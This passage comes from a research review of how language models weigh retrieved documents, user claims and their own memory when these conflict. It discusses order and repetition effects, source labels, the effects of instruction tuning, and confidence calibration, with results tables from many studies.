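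The 14.6% figure is probably too low, even for small models. A passage qualified if the answer's words appeared anywhere in it, perhaps only in passing. The scoring required an exact match, so long but correct responses counted as wrong, and accepting them would raise the figure to about 21%. The models also ran in a compressed form. Llama2-7B, which is no larger than these models, reached 77% in the experiment by Kortukov and colleagues, where the passages came from reading-comprehension datasets and the scoring accepted equivalent answers. A model with seven billion parameters can evidently read, but researchers studying conflict in models of this size should first check that the models can answer from each passage alone, so that they don't mistake poor reading for poor judgement.

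### Why most models counted as impressionable

By 2026, researchers had found the same lopsided behaviour in many more models. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, the prompt could contain a claim from a user, a claim from a document, both or neither.

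They calculated how often a model kept a right answer when shown a wrong claim, and how often it replaced a wrong answer with a right claim. A model that did each at least half the time was "selective". A model that accepted corrections at least half the time but kept its right answers less than half the time was "impressionable". Depending on the dataset and on who made the claim, 66.7 to 96.3% of the models were impressionable. On average, they accepted 78 to 90% of the corrections and kept only 31 to 41% of their right answers. They deferred to documents more than to users.

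The behaviour isn't necessarily as bad as the label suggests. The claims followed templates, so true and false ones looked alike, and neither came with much evidence. The model had only its memory to tell them apart. Even a model that weighed each claim correctly against its memory would sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims, which makes deference look bad, but the prompt didn't include that proportion.

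The size of the change in probabilities is harder to justify. On the common-sense questions, wrong claims cut the probability of the right answer by 7.3 bits on average, or a factor of about 160. Even a source of reliability 0.95 justifies changing the odds by a factor of only 19. When the user and the document made opposite claims, the effects largely cancelled out, as they should for two equally reliable sources.

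These results do not fully match those of *ClashEval*, where GPT-4o followed wrong documents more often than four of the other five models. Here, GPT-4o and its smaller version relied on memory more than the Llama or Qwen models did. The two experiments used different questions, prompts and comparison models, each of which can greatly affect the results.

### Wording and task

Fouilhé and colleagues show that a small change in a prompt's wording can determine whether a model favours a false claim in the prompt or its own memory. Their basic prompt states a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asks for the country's capital. With that question, Qwen3-14B never preferred the capital it had memorised. When the prompt kept the same false claim but replaced the question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", the model preferred the memorised capital 95%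 of the time.

Irrelevant text could also have a large effect. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, a small research model. The same paragraph lowered the share by up to 39 percentage points in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

Other patterns were more consistent but not universal. Larger models tended to favour memory more, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the models and topics. Part of the reason is that the smaller Pythia models could not recall a single book's author even without a conflict, so on that topic they had no remembered answer to favour over the prompt. Models also tended to favour memory for countries that appear often in text, as the researchers expected, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

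The researchers gave every model raw text without chat formatting and scored very short answers. A deployed assistant might be more consistent across prompts. Still, testing with a single prompt template is not enough to establish whether a model relies more on retrieved documents or on its memory.

The task also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the underlying conflict the same and changed the task the model had to perform. Suppose a model has learned that boulders from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. One passage gives the same explanation, another gives a plausible alternative, that the gravity of Mars caused them, and a third gives an implausible one, that a dance party did.

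Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When they were told to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. Memory interfered despite this instruction even in GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, which scored about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its memory than on passages that agreed with it.

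GPT-5.2 also failed to reliably follow the reverse instruction, which was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contrary claim, and 71.8% when the claim was implausible. So a frontier model from the end of 2025 could not reliably use only the passage or only its memory when told to. These scores count the model's earlier belief as the correct answer, and the questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable. The fall to 33.7% therefore shows that the model followed its memory less often, but not whether its answers became less accurate.

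The same interference can distort research on the subject, because many studies use a language model to grade answers. Sun and colleagues had a model answer a question about treating toothache from a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The response repeated the passage faithfully and included the expected answer, that home treatment is possible, but the grader, GPT-4o, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 responses, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance).

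### How instruction tuning changes reliance on documents

Some of these differences come from training. Instruction tuning takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on examples of requests and good responses. Many of these requests include a text to work from, so one might expect instruction tuning to make models rely more on documents.

Training a model on examples that include passages can make it rely on its memory even when a passage contradicts it. Goyal and colleagues (2024) called this effect context-parametric inversion, and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises the mechanism. A training example might supply a passage about France and ask for its capital. The model already knows the answer, so it can respond correctly without reading the passage, and the training update strengthens the habit of recalling. If a large share of the examples are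 like this, the habit carries over to cases where the passage contradicts the model's memory. Training examples that contain such contradictions have the opposite effect, because the model must read the passage to produce the response that training rewards.

The training data may also contain too few requests that depend on supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction-tuning datasets and found that such requests were rare in all of them. It proposes that models learn from this kind of data to give the user's text less weight. The rarity is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

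Simply adding more document-based examples to training can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Its responses also became shorter, but the drop remained when the researchers compared only responses of similar length.

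Across the models that Owusu and Feldman tested, certainty predicted resistance to irrelevant numbers more consistently after post-training (instruction tuning and the stages after it) than before. They caution that the base models may just express certainty on different scales, since greater certainty also went with greater resistance within each base model, though only marginally in one.

Post-training makes some models rely more on the prompt and others rely more on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the two directly and found that post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. For questions about who wrote a book, the 8-billion-parameter models moved about 60 points in opposite directions. Li and colleagues found that post-training shifted influence from users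 to documents in both the Llama and Qwen families. Their result does not show whether documents outweigh memory, because a model can favour documents over users and still rely on its memory more than either. An operator who replaces one model with another, or with a newly tuned version of the same one, cannot assume that the replacement will treat documents the same way.

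## How models choose between documents that contradict each other

A search usually returns several documents, which can contradict each other as well as the model's memory. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) retrieved an average of 9.58 web paragraphs for each of 1,814 questions and found explicit contradictions in 57.2% of cases. Liu and Roth cite a lower figure, 25%, for a different set of questions.

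A model should choose between contradictory documents based on their content, but it may also respond to their order, how often a claim appears, or the source named beside it. It should give such a cue weight only if the cue helps show which document is right.

If two equally reliable documents contradict each other, they cancel out, and the model should fall back on its memory. In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with two passages in random order, one supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it. Every model kept its remembered answer more than half the time. Su and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but relying on memory was the right choice because they had selected questions that the models could already answer correctly.

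### Order

Changing the order of two documents does not change how reliable they are, so it should not change the answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents arguing one side or the other. Four models answered from memory, then received one document that agreed with their answer and one that disagreed. All four were more likely to keep their answer when the agreeing document came first, but the effect was small. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer.

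Yang and colleagues found a much larger preference for the first passage in their dataset of 5,781 conflicts. They measured this preference on the three conflict types that call for a balanced summary, where every passage deserves some space. They used a small separate model to estimate how probable the summary's wording was, given different subsets of the passages. A passage's contribution is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability when the passage is added. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The equal share is one divided by the average number of passages.

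| Conflict type | Average number of passages | Equal share | First passage's share | First passage's share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 2.9 | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Granularity | 5.4 | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| Perspective | 4.5 | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% |

The first passage also dominated in the other six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dataset might have happened to put the most useful passage first. The shuffling test rules this out only if "first" refers to the shuffled order, which the paper implies but does not state. Yang and colleagues conclude that shuffling does not remove the bias. Shuffling can't remove it because some passage always comes first, but it does stop the same source from benefiting every time, which is why Naphade recommends it.

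The automatic measure may overstate the imbalance. Two people rated how much each passage had contributed to a sample of summaries, and their ratings were more even. On a scale from 0 (equal contributions) to 100, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of conflicting perspectives scored 15.9 with the human ratings and 36.9 with the automatic measure. However, the raters used a five-point scale, which could not capture extreme inequality. A summary can also take most of its wording from the first passage without adopting its conclusion. Naphade measured whether the answer itself changed, which may be why the effect in that study is so much smaller.

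Su and colleagues found the opposite tendency in 2024, with larger models favouring later passages. When the contradicting passage came last, LLaMA2-7B kept its remembered answer in 56.4% of cases and LLaMA2-70B in only 39.0%. However, the larger model also kept its answer about 11.5 points less often when the passages were in random order, so order explains only roughly 6 points of the gap.

The studies may disagree because they laid out their prompts differently. Su and colleagues put the question after the passages, while Naphade put it before them, and in both cases the models favoured the passage next to the question. Neither study moved the question to test this explanation. Model size can't account for the disagreement, since Llama-3.1-70B favoured earlier documents in GroupQA.

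In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied whether order matters when the passages come from a real search. They first ran a controlled test with one helpful passage among four unhelpful ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered 82.7% of questions correctly when the helpful passage came last, 80.8% when it came first, and 79.0% when it came second, the worst position.

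Cuconasu and colleagues then gave four models the top five results from a search pipeline in several orders, including the search ranking, its reverse, a random order, and two orders designed around each model's favoured positions. None of the other orders gave significantly different accuracy from the random one. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. The researchers attribute this to distracting passages among the search results. With embedding search, more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten. Moving the top results to a favoured position therefore gives more weight to distracting passages as well as helpful ones.

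This result is compatible with an order effect when documents conflict, for two reasons. First, the distracting passages looked relevant but lacked the answer, whereas a conflicting passage supports a rival answer. Second, accuracy is an average over many questions, so a new order could make the model follow different sources, correcting some answers and spoiling just as many others, without changing the average. An operator who cares about average accuracy can probably ignore order, but a user with one contested question might get a different answer because of it. Researchers can cancel the effect by running each case in two orders and averaging the results, as *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) does, but a user normally sees the answer from only one order.

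### Repetition

Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence, while copies of one report should count only once. To test whether models make this distinction, Naphade gave them sets of documents that all opposed their original answer. Some sets contained different documents, while others contained several versions of one document, reworded by a language model.

The paraphrases changed more answers than the different documents did, by between 6 and 12 percentage points for each model. Depending on the model, paraphrases reversed 69.8–76.5% of answers, and different documents reversed 62.9–67.6%.

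However, when a model changed its answer, it needed fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents were more persuasive when the prompt held one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. GroupQA has an average of only four or five documents on each side of a question, while the test allowed up to ten. Naphade does not report matching the number of documents and paraphrases, so the sets of paraphrases may have been larger.

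The effect was also weaker when the prompt already contained one document on each side. In that setting, Llama-3.1-70B gave more weight to different documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes still favoured the paraphrases. A search on a contested question often returns both sides, so the one-sided test probably overstates how much repetition matters in ordinary use.

### Named sources

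The name of a source can be better evidence than the order of the documents or how often a claim is repeated. A civil registry, for example, is more likely than an anonymous social media account to have someone's date of birth right.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models respond to such labels. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional person, place or organisation. The tables differed in one fact, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The sources were invented too, with names like "Matthew Chen" or "@GrantedMortal7505", so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. The researchers compared the probability of each answer with and without the labels, and ran every pair in both orders.

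The models' combined ranking put government sources first and newspapers second, followed by individual people and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either people or social media accounts. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

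The ranking is sensible for the kinds of facts in these tables, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, but it is not a general rule. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Popularity is an even weaker guide, because an account can gain followers without being accurate.

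When neither table had a source, the models had no good reason to choose either. Yet most rarely abstained, even when the prompt offered "Can't be answered" as an option. Eight of the 13 gave that option less than 10% probability on average, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half.

Repetition could overturn the models' ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media accounts whose claim appeared in a table. The models' preference shifted by an average of 33.9 points when two accounts each had a copy of the table, and by 30.0 points when the same account and table appeared twice, although this added no new source. It shifted by only 6.2 points when a single table named both accounts. All the models favoured the government source when the social media table appeared once, but switched to the social media claim when the table appeared twice.

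Following two accounts over one government source can be reasonable. If each account is independently right 70% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by 5.4, while a government source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4. But repeating the table adds no evidence to what the two accounts already provide. The models responded mostly to the repeated text, and a second source added only about 4 to 6 points.

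Schuster and colleagues tried to correct the effect of repetition with a prompt that told the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition. The prompt helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this reduced the repetition effect by 78.3% in conflicts between government and social media sources, neither of which had appeared in training. The test used the same kind of table as the training, so the method may not work as well on ordinary web pages.

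Even false labels influence models. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware* (2024), Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 were more likely to attribute their answers to documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had written those documents. Operators therefore need to check source labels before adding them to the prompt.

It is harder to tell how much a source's prestige sways a model, apart from its arguments. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models arguments about 107 controversial issues and found that these often changed the models' positions. They conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. But the arguments all came from one curated collection of authoritative material, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authority.

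### The user as a source

Users sometimes include claims in their questions that contradict the retrieved documents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* with pairs of passages that were similar apart from the answer. They put one passage in the user's question and supplied the other as a search result. False passages from the user misled six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama2, more easily than false search results did. The difference was threefold in the most extreme cases.

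Li, Chu and colleagues found the reverse. Their 27 models, most of them newer, deferred to documents more than to users. The later experiment also used short claims based on templates, while the earlier one used full passages. An example prompt in the earlier paper places the user's text before the search results, so a preference for text that comes first may have contributed to the effect.

Whether a model should defer to the user depends on the question. Users usually have better information about their own symptoms or plans than any database contains. But in the paper's example, the user has heard that Steve Jobs became the head of OpenAI and has no special knowledge that would outweigh a document naming Sam Altman.

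### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

Models often detect a contradiction but still fail to resolve it. When Naphade asked the four models whether their documents conflicted, the models recognised the contradiction about 90% of the time. But among the seven models that Yang and colleagues tested, the highest accuracy was 68.0% on temporal conflicts, 61.5% on misinformation and 44.3% on inferential conflicts.

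Models are also poor at identifying which document most influenced their answers. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model picked the right one on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Asking the models to reason step by step shifted their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the prompt placed the reasoning after the answer, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning beforehand would help.

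Yang and colleagues looked for signs of conflict in the models' activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its output. For each conflicting prompt, they made a consistent version by removing passages until the rest agreed. They then trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish the two versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers in the middle to late layers reached an AUROC above 0.85 for most conflict types. The classifiers detected temporal conflicts and ambiguities in earlier layers than misinformation and faulty reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

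The classifier may have relied partly on differences other than conflict. Removing passages made the consistent prompts shorter, and in some cases it also removed text that GPT-5 had written for the dataset. These differences can't always have been enough to tell the prompts apart, because the classifier performed near chance on news articles that covered the same event with different slants, even though the consistent prompts there were also missing passages. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the activations contain information about the conflict, not that the model uses it when it answers.

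The preference for the first passage also appeared in the model's activations. Yang and colleagues ran the model on each passage separately and averaged the activations as a neutral reference point. They then ran it on a prompt containing all the passages. In every layer, the activations from this prompt were shifted from the average toward those for the first passage.

To correct the lean, they used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. They first computed a direction from 20% of the data:

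u = (μ − c) ÷ |μ − c|

Here μ is the average neutral reference point and c is the average activation for the combined prompts. They then added u to the activations at every step while the model answered the remaining questions. For comparison, they tried a direction that makes the model rely more on the whole prompt, without trying to balance the passages.

| Model and conflict type | Accuracy without steering | Steering toward balance | Steering toward the whole prompt |
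|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, inferential | 24.8% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misinformation | 27.5% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporal | 19.5% | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, inferential | 35.7% | 45.7% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, misinformation | 51.8% | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, temporal | 63.2% | 64.1% | 65.5% |

Steering toward balance raised accuracy in all six cases and beat the alternative in five. Yang and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the bias lies in the model's internal representations. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the alternative produced half to four fifths of the gain, so the model may have improved largely by relying more on the prompt, regardless of the order of the passages.

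Steering also made Llama-3.1-8B's summaries more even for all three summary types. GPT-OSS-20B's summaries became more even for ambiguity and perspective conflicts but slightly less so for granularity. The method needs access to the model's activations, so users of proprietary models cannot apply it. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether steering made the models' confidence more reliable.

### Which preferences count as anchoring

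The clearest case of anchoring is that models favor a claim more when text from a single source is repeated. The second copy adds no evidence, so this shift is an error, and in *Whose Facts Win?* it was large enough to reverse the models' choices.

Naphade presented the same documents in both orders, so the order effect in GroupQA is also anchoring, though it is much smaller. In a deployed system, the top result may deserve some extra weight if the search engine considers a site's standing, but not if it ranks by relevance alone.

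A source's label is a weak cue, but a model can reasonably prefer a government source to an anonymous account if the label is accurate and the source is in a position to know. When two equal documents disagree, the model can reasonably rely on its memory if that memory is well calibrated. Deferring to the user is reasonable only when the user is likely to know more about the subject than the documents do.

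We could call any of these preferences uncalibrated anchoring only with evidence that the model's confidence stays high when other documents disagree. GroupQA comes closest to providing this evidence, because Naphade recorded the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no". But its questions have no agreed answers, so we cannot tell from the data whether those probabilities were too high.

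## Whether confidence falls when the documents disagree

Chen, Zhang and Choi found in 2022 that contradictory passages barely changed models' confidence. Researchers have since tested newer models with real and invented documents, and measured confidence in several ways.

### Calibration with and without retrieval

To find out whether retrieval corrects overconfidence, we need to compare the same model's calibration with and without it, as an appendix to *NOVA* does. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same questions without passages, with passages from keyword search, and with passages from embedding search. The models stated their confidence as a percentage. The table averages the results over four sets of questions.

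| Model | No retrieval: ECE / AUROC | Keyword search: ECE / AUROC | Embedding search: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.538 / 0.587 | 0.455 / 0.641 | 0.472 / 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.576 / 0.646 | 0.463 / 0.655 | 0.517 / 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.563 / 0.622 | 0.418 / 0.668 | 0.429 / 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.682 / 0.531 | 0.520 / 0.606 | 0.548 / 0.609 |

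Retrieval lowered every model's average ECE by 0.06 to 0.16, but each average stayed above 0.4. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. They also tried three prompt styles, including step-by-step reasoning, and none brought any model's average below 0.4.

Liu and colleagues suggest that passages about the subject of a question may help a model identify gaps in its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that retrieval made the answers more accurate. If a model always states 90% confidence and retrieval raises its accuracy from 35% to 47%, its ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.43 even though its confidence has not changed. The comparison reports only ECE and AUROC, so it cannot rule this out. AUROC would not improve if the model always stated the same confidence. It rose in seven of the eight comparisons, but by less than 0.08.

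Accuracy gains of that size are plausible. In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in RAG, several retrieval methods raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on scientific claims from 45% to about 70%, though one method lowered it to 42%.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, retrieval slightly worsened calibration in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the increases in expected calibration error (ECE) were smaller than the reported margin of error of about 0.035.

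### One true passage and two false ones

Ordinary search results mix true, false and useless passages, so Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They gave the model one correct passage, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were false, on topic but unhelpful, or irrelevant.

Adding two false passages barely changed the models' average confidence, but ECE rose by 31.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These figures must be percentage points rather than relative increases, because ECE went from about 0.1 to more than 0.4. The models' confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling by 9.1 and 16.1 points respectively.

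In one example, the question is about the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. The correct passage gives Rigel VII, and the two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama-3.1-8B noted that the passages conflicted, then answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence, which it called "moderate". If the three passages are equally credible and the model has no useful knowledge of its own, its confidence in each answer should be about 33%.

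The test is harsh because two of the three passages are always false. On yes-or-no questions, both false passages support the same wrong answer, so a model that follows the majority will always be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC on StrategyQA fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, so it was usually more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. A sensible reader who didn't know the test's design might also have trusted two passages over one. The high ECE on these questions therefore results largely from misleading evidence.

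The other datasets are better evidence of a fault in the models. Their false passages could contain different wrong answers, as in the *Simpsons* example, so no answer had a majority and confidence should have fallen.

When Liu and colleagues added unhelpful or irrelevant passages to the correct one, the models' average confidence rose, although the additions contained no evidence for the answer. But when Llama-3.1-8B received only irrelevant passages, its AUROC was 0.74, better than with the correct passage alone (0.68). When it received only false passages, its AUROC was 0.42 and its ECE was 0.78. Its confidence was evidently of some use in telling right answers from wrong ones when no passage contained an answer, but not when a passage contained a wrong one.

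### The same two web pages in either order

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested conflicts between real web pages using HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions under five conditions: no page, the correct page, the incorrect page, and both pages in each order.

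Han and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the higher of the probabilities it gave to "YES" and "NO" as its next token, rather than asking it to state its confidence. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3% / 0.178 | 82.8% / 0.081 | 34.2% / 0.535 | 70.5% / 0.145 | 61.5% / 0.232 |
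| Meditron3-8B | 83.4% / 0.164 | 90.4% / 0.082 | 42.8% / 0.316 | 78.5% / 0.048 | 71.3% / 0.022 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8% / 0.150 | 92.0% / 0.059 | 44.2% / 0.482 | 84.7% / 0.093 | 65.3% / 0.260 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% / 0.207 | 94.9% / 0.048 | 41.1% / 0.575 | 86.6% / 0.124 | 72.9% / 0.249 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% / 0.151 | 95.2% / 0.038 | 56.2% / 0.395 | 91.1% / 0.074 | 75.9% / 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% / 0.059 | 94.5% / 0.033 | 36.5% / 0.435 | 83.6% / 0.021 | 81.5% / 0.035 |
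| Average | 82.4% / 0.151 | 91.6% / 0.057 | 42.5% / 0.456 | 82.5% / 0.084 | 71.4% / 0.168 |

Confidence fell when the researchers added the incorrect page to the correct one, but accuracy fell more. With the correct page first, average confidence fell by 4.8 percentage points and accuracy by 9.1. With the incorrect page first, confidence fell by 6.0 points and accuracy by 20.2.

When two equally credible pages disagree, a model should answer from memory, which was right 82.4% of the time. Accuracy would then have dropped by about 9 points whichever page came first, and well-calibrated confidence would have dropped with it. Instead, when the incorrect page came first, the models were 11 points less accurate than with no page.

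Averaged over the two orders, the conflicting pages lowered accuracy from 82.4% with no page to 77.0%. Average expected calibration error (ECE) also fell, from 0.151 to 0.126, so retrieval can make a model's confidence slightly more reliable while making its answers less accurate.

The models differed widely in how much their confidence fell when their accuracy did. When the incorrect page came first, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 22 points from its level with the correct page alone, but its confidence fell by only 1.7. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 13 points and its confidence by 10.7, so it remained well calibrated. It is the newest of the six models, but one model is not enough to show that newer models are better calibrated.

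Meditron3-8B, a medical model, had an even lower ECE, 0.022, but for a less reassuring reason. Its scores imply that it was underconfident with the correct page alone, averaging about 82% confidence while answering 90.4% of questions correctly. Putting the incorrect page before the correct one lowered its confidence half as much as its accuracy, which happened to bring the two close together.

Adding the correct page to the incorrect one changed average confidence by less than one point, whichever page came first. The models may have ignored the contradiction, or the correct page may have had opposing effects on their confidence. If a model remembered the right answer, the incorrect page already conflicted with its memory. Adding the correct page then introduced a conflict between the pages but also supported the model's memory, so confidence could reasonably rise or fall.

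Reversing the two pages changed 18.6% of answers on average but changed average confidence by only about one point. When a yes-or-no answer flips, exactly one of the two answers is right, so the model's average confidence across both should be 50%. But Qwen3-8B, asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the incorrect page did, with almost 100% confidence both times.

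This is uncalibrated anchoring, although the two pages in the example conflict less than their labels suggest. The page labeled "correct" says that exercise raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, while the other says that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol, so both could be true.

All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, though the difference was not statistically significant for Qwen3.5-9B. But in *NOVA*, calibration was best when the correct passage came last. Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE was 0.445 with the correct passage last and 0.525 with it first. Both experiments put the question before the documents, so closeness to the question cannot explain both results.

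When sources conflict, an operator might have the model answer only if its confidence is high. Han and colleagues found that this worked poorly with misleading evidence. When the model had only the incorrect page, answering just the most confident quarter of questions lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. When it had both pages, with the incorrect one first, doing so raised accuracy by 9.7 points.

They also trained a detector to predict confident mistakes from the model's uncertainty and from embeddings of the question and pages. Combining the detector with confidence raised accuracy on the chosen quarter by a further 33.4 points when the model was given only the incorrect page, and by 14.4 points when it was given both pages with the incorrect one first. But they trained a separate detector for each condition, and a deployed system would not have information about which condition applied.

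They built another detector to predict large drops in confidence compared with the model's confidence when it saw only the correct page. When the model saw both pages with the incorrect one first, this detector was worse at identifying mistakes than the model's raw confidence (AUROC 0.581 against 0.655). A large drop in confidence was therefore not a reliable sign that an answer was wrong.

### When steady confidence does little harm

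Confidence that stays high despite a contradiction is only a problem if the answers become less accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found cases where accuracy mostly did not fall. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, varied the evidence in the prompt, and had the models state their confidence in words.

The mixed evidence in the table was a true passage followed by contradictory versions of half its sentences. For arithmetic, the passage was a worked solution. Each cell gives average confidence, then accuracy.

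| Model and subject | No evidence | True evidence | False evidence | Mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, science | 85.1% / 67.0% | 94.3% / 84.1% | 82.7% / 57.2% | 94.5% / 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, trivia | 82.7% / 84.6% | 92.2% / 87.9% | 79.7% / 70.2% | 92.5% / 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, arithmetic | 74.0% / 7.8% | 99.8% / 95.1% | 93.1% / 2.3% | 94.9% / 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% / 73.0% | 98.6% / 91.5% | 87.5% / 67.5% | 97.7% / 90.5% |
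| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% / 94.0% | 93.3% / 96.0% | 86.6% / 86.0% | 92.6% / 95.5% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92.4% / 24.0% | 99.1% / 97.0% | 88.3% / 16.5% | 95.7% / 96.0% |

In most rows, the models were almost as confident with mixed evidence as with true evidence, and almost as accurate. The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo on arithmetic, where accuracy fell by 17.4 points and confidence by only 4.9.

The ratio of true to false evidence may explain much of the difference from *NOVA*. Kim and colleagues added about one false sentence for every two true ones, whereas Liu and colleagues added two false passages to one true one. In both experiments, the contradiction barely changed the models' confidence. This did little harm when most of the evidence was true, but made the models badly overconfident when most of it was false. The GPT models may also have been better at resolving conflicts, but the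 two experiments differ in too many ways to show this.

Kim and colleagues compared the models' behaviour with Bayesian rules, under which confidence in a claim should rise with supporting evidence, fall with opposing evidence, and stay the same with irrelevant evidence. The models' confidence did rise with supporting evidence. When the evidence was false, confidence usually fell, but the fall was statistically significant only for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5-turbo became much more confident in its arithmetic when given a false solution, although its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

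Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on science questions from 85.1% to 71.4%, while its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. In *NOVA*, irrelevant passages raised confidence instead, but there they accompanied a correct passage.

Kim and colleagues separately varied how strong the evidence was, for instance by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous post. Stronger evidence consistently raised models' verbal confidence but did not always improve their accuracy or calibration.

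These comparisons are not a strict test of Bayesian updating, because the model's answer can change. Suppose a model gives one answer at 85% confidence, then reads a false passage and gives a different answer at 83%. Its reported confidence has barely moved, but its confidence in the original answer can now be at most 17%. A strict test has to follow one answer throughout, or at least separate the cases where the answer changes from the rest.

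### Five rules for confidence after retrieval

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms, each of which compares a model's uncertainty before and after it receives a document.

| Axiom | Does the answer change? | What the document supports | Required uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | No | The answer | Lower |
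| Negatively consistent | No | Contradicts the answer | Higher |
| Positively changed | Yes | The new answer, against the old one | Lower |
| Negatively changed | Yes | The old answer, against the new one | Higher |
| Neutrally consistent | No | Neither: it is unrelated | About the same |

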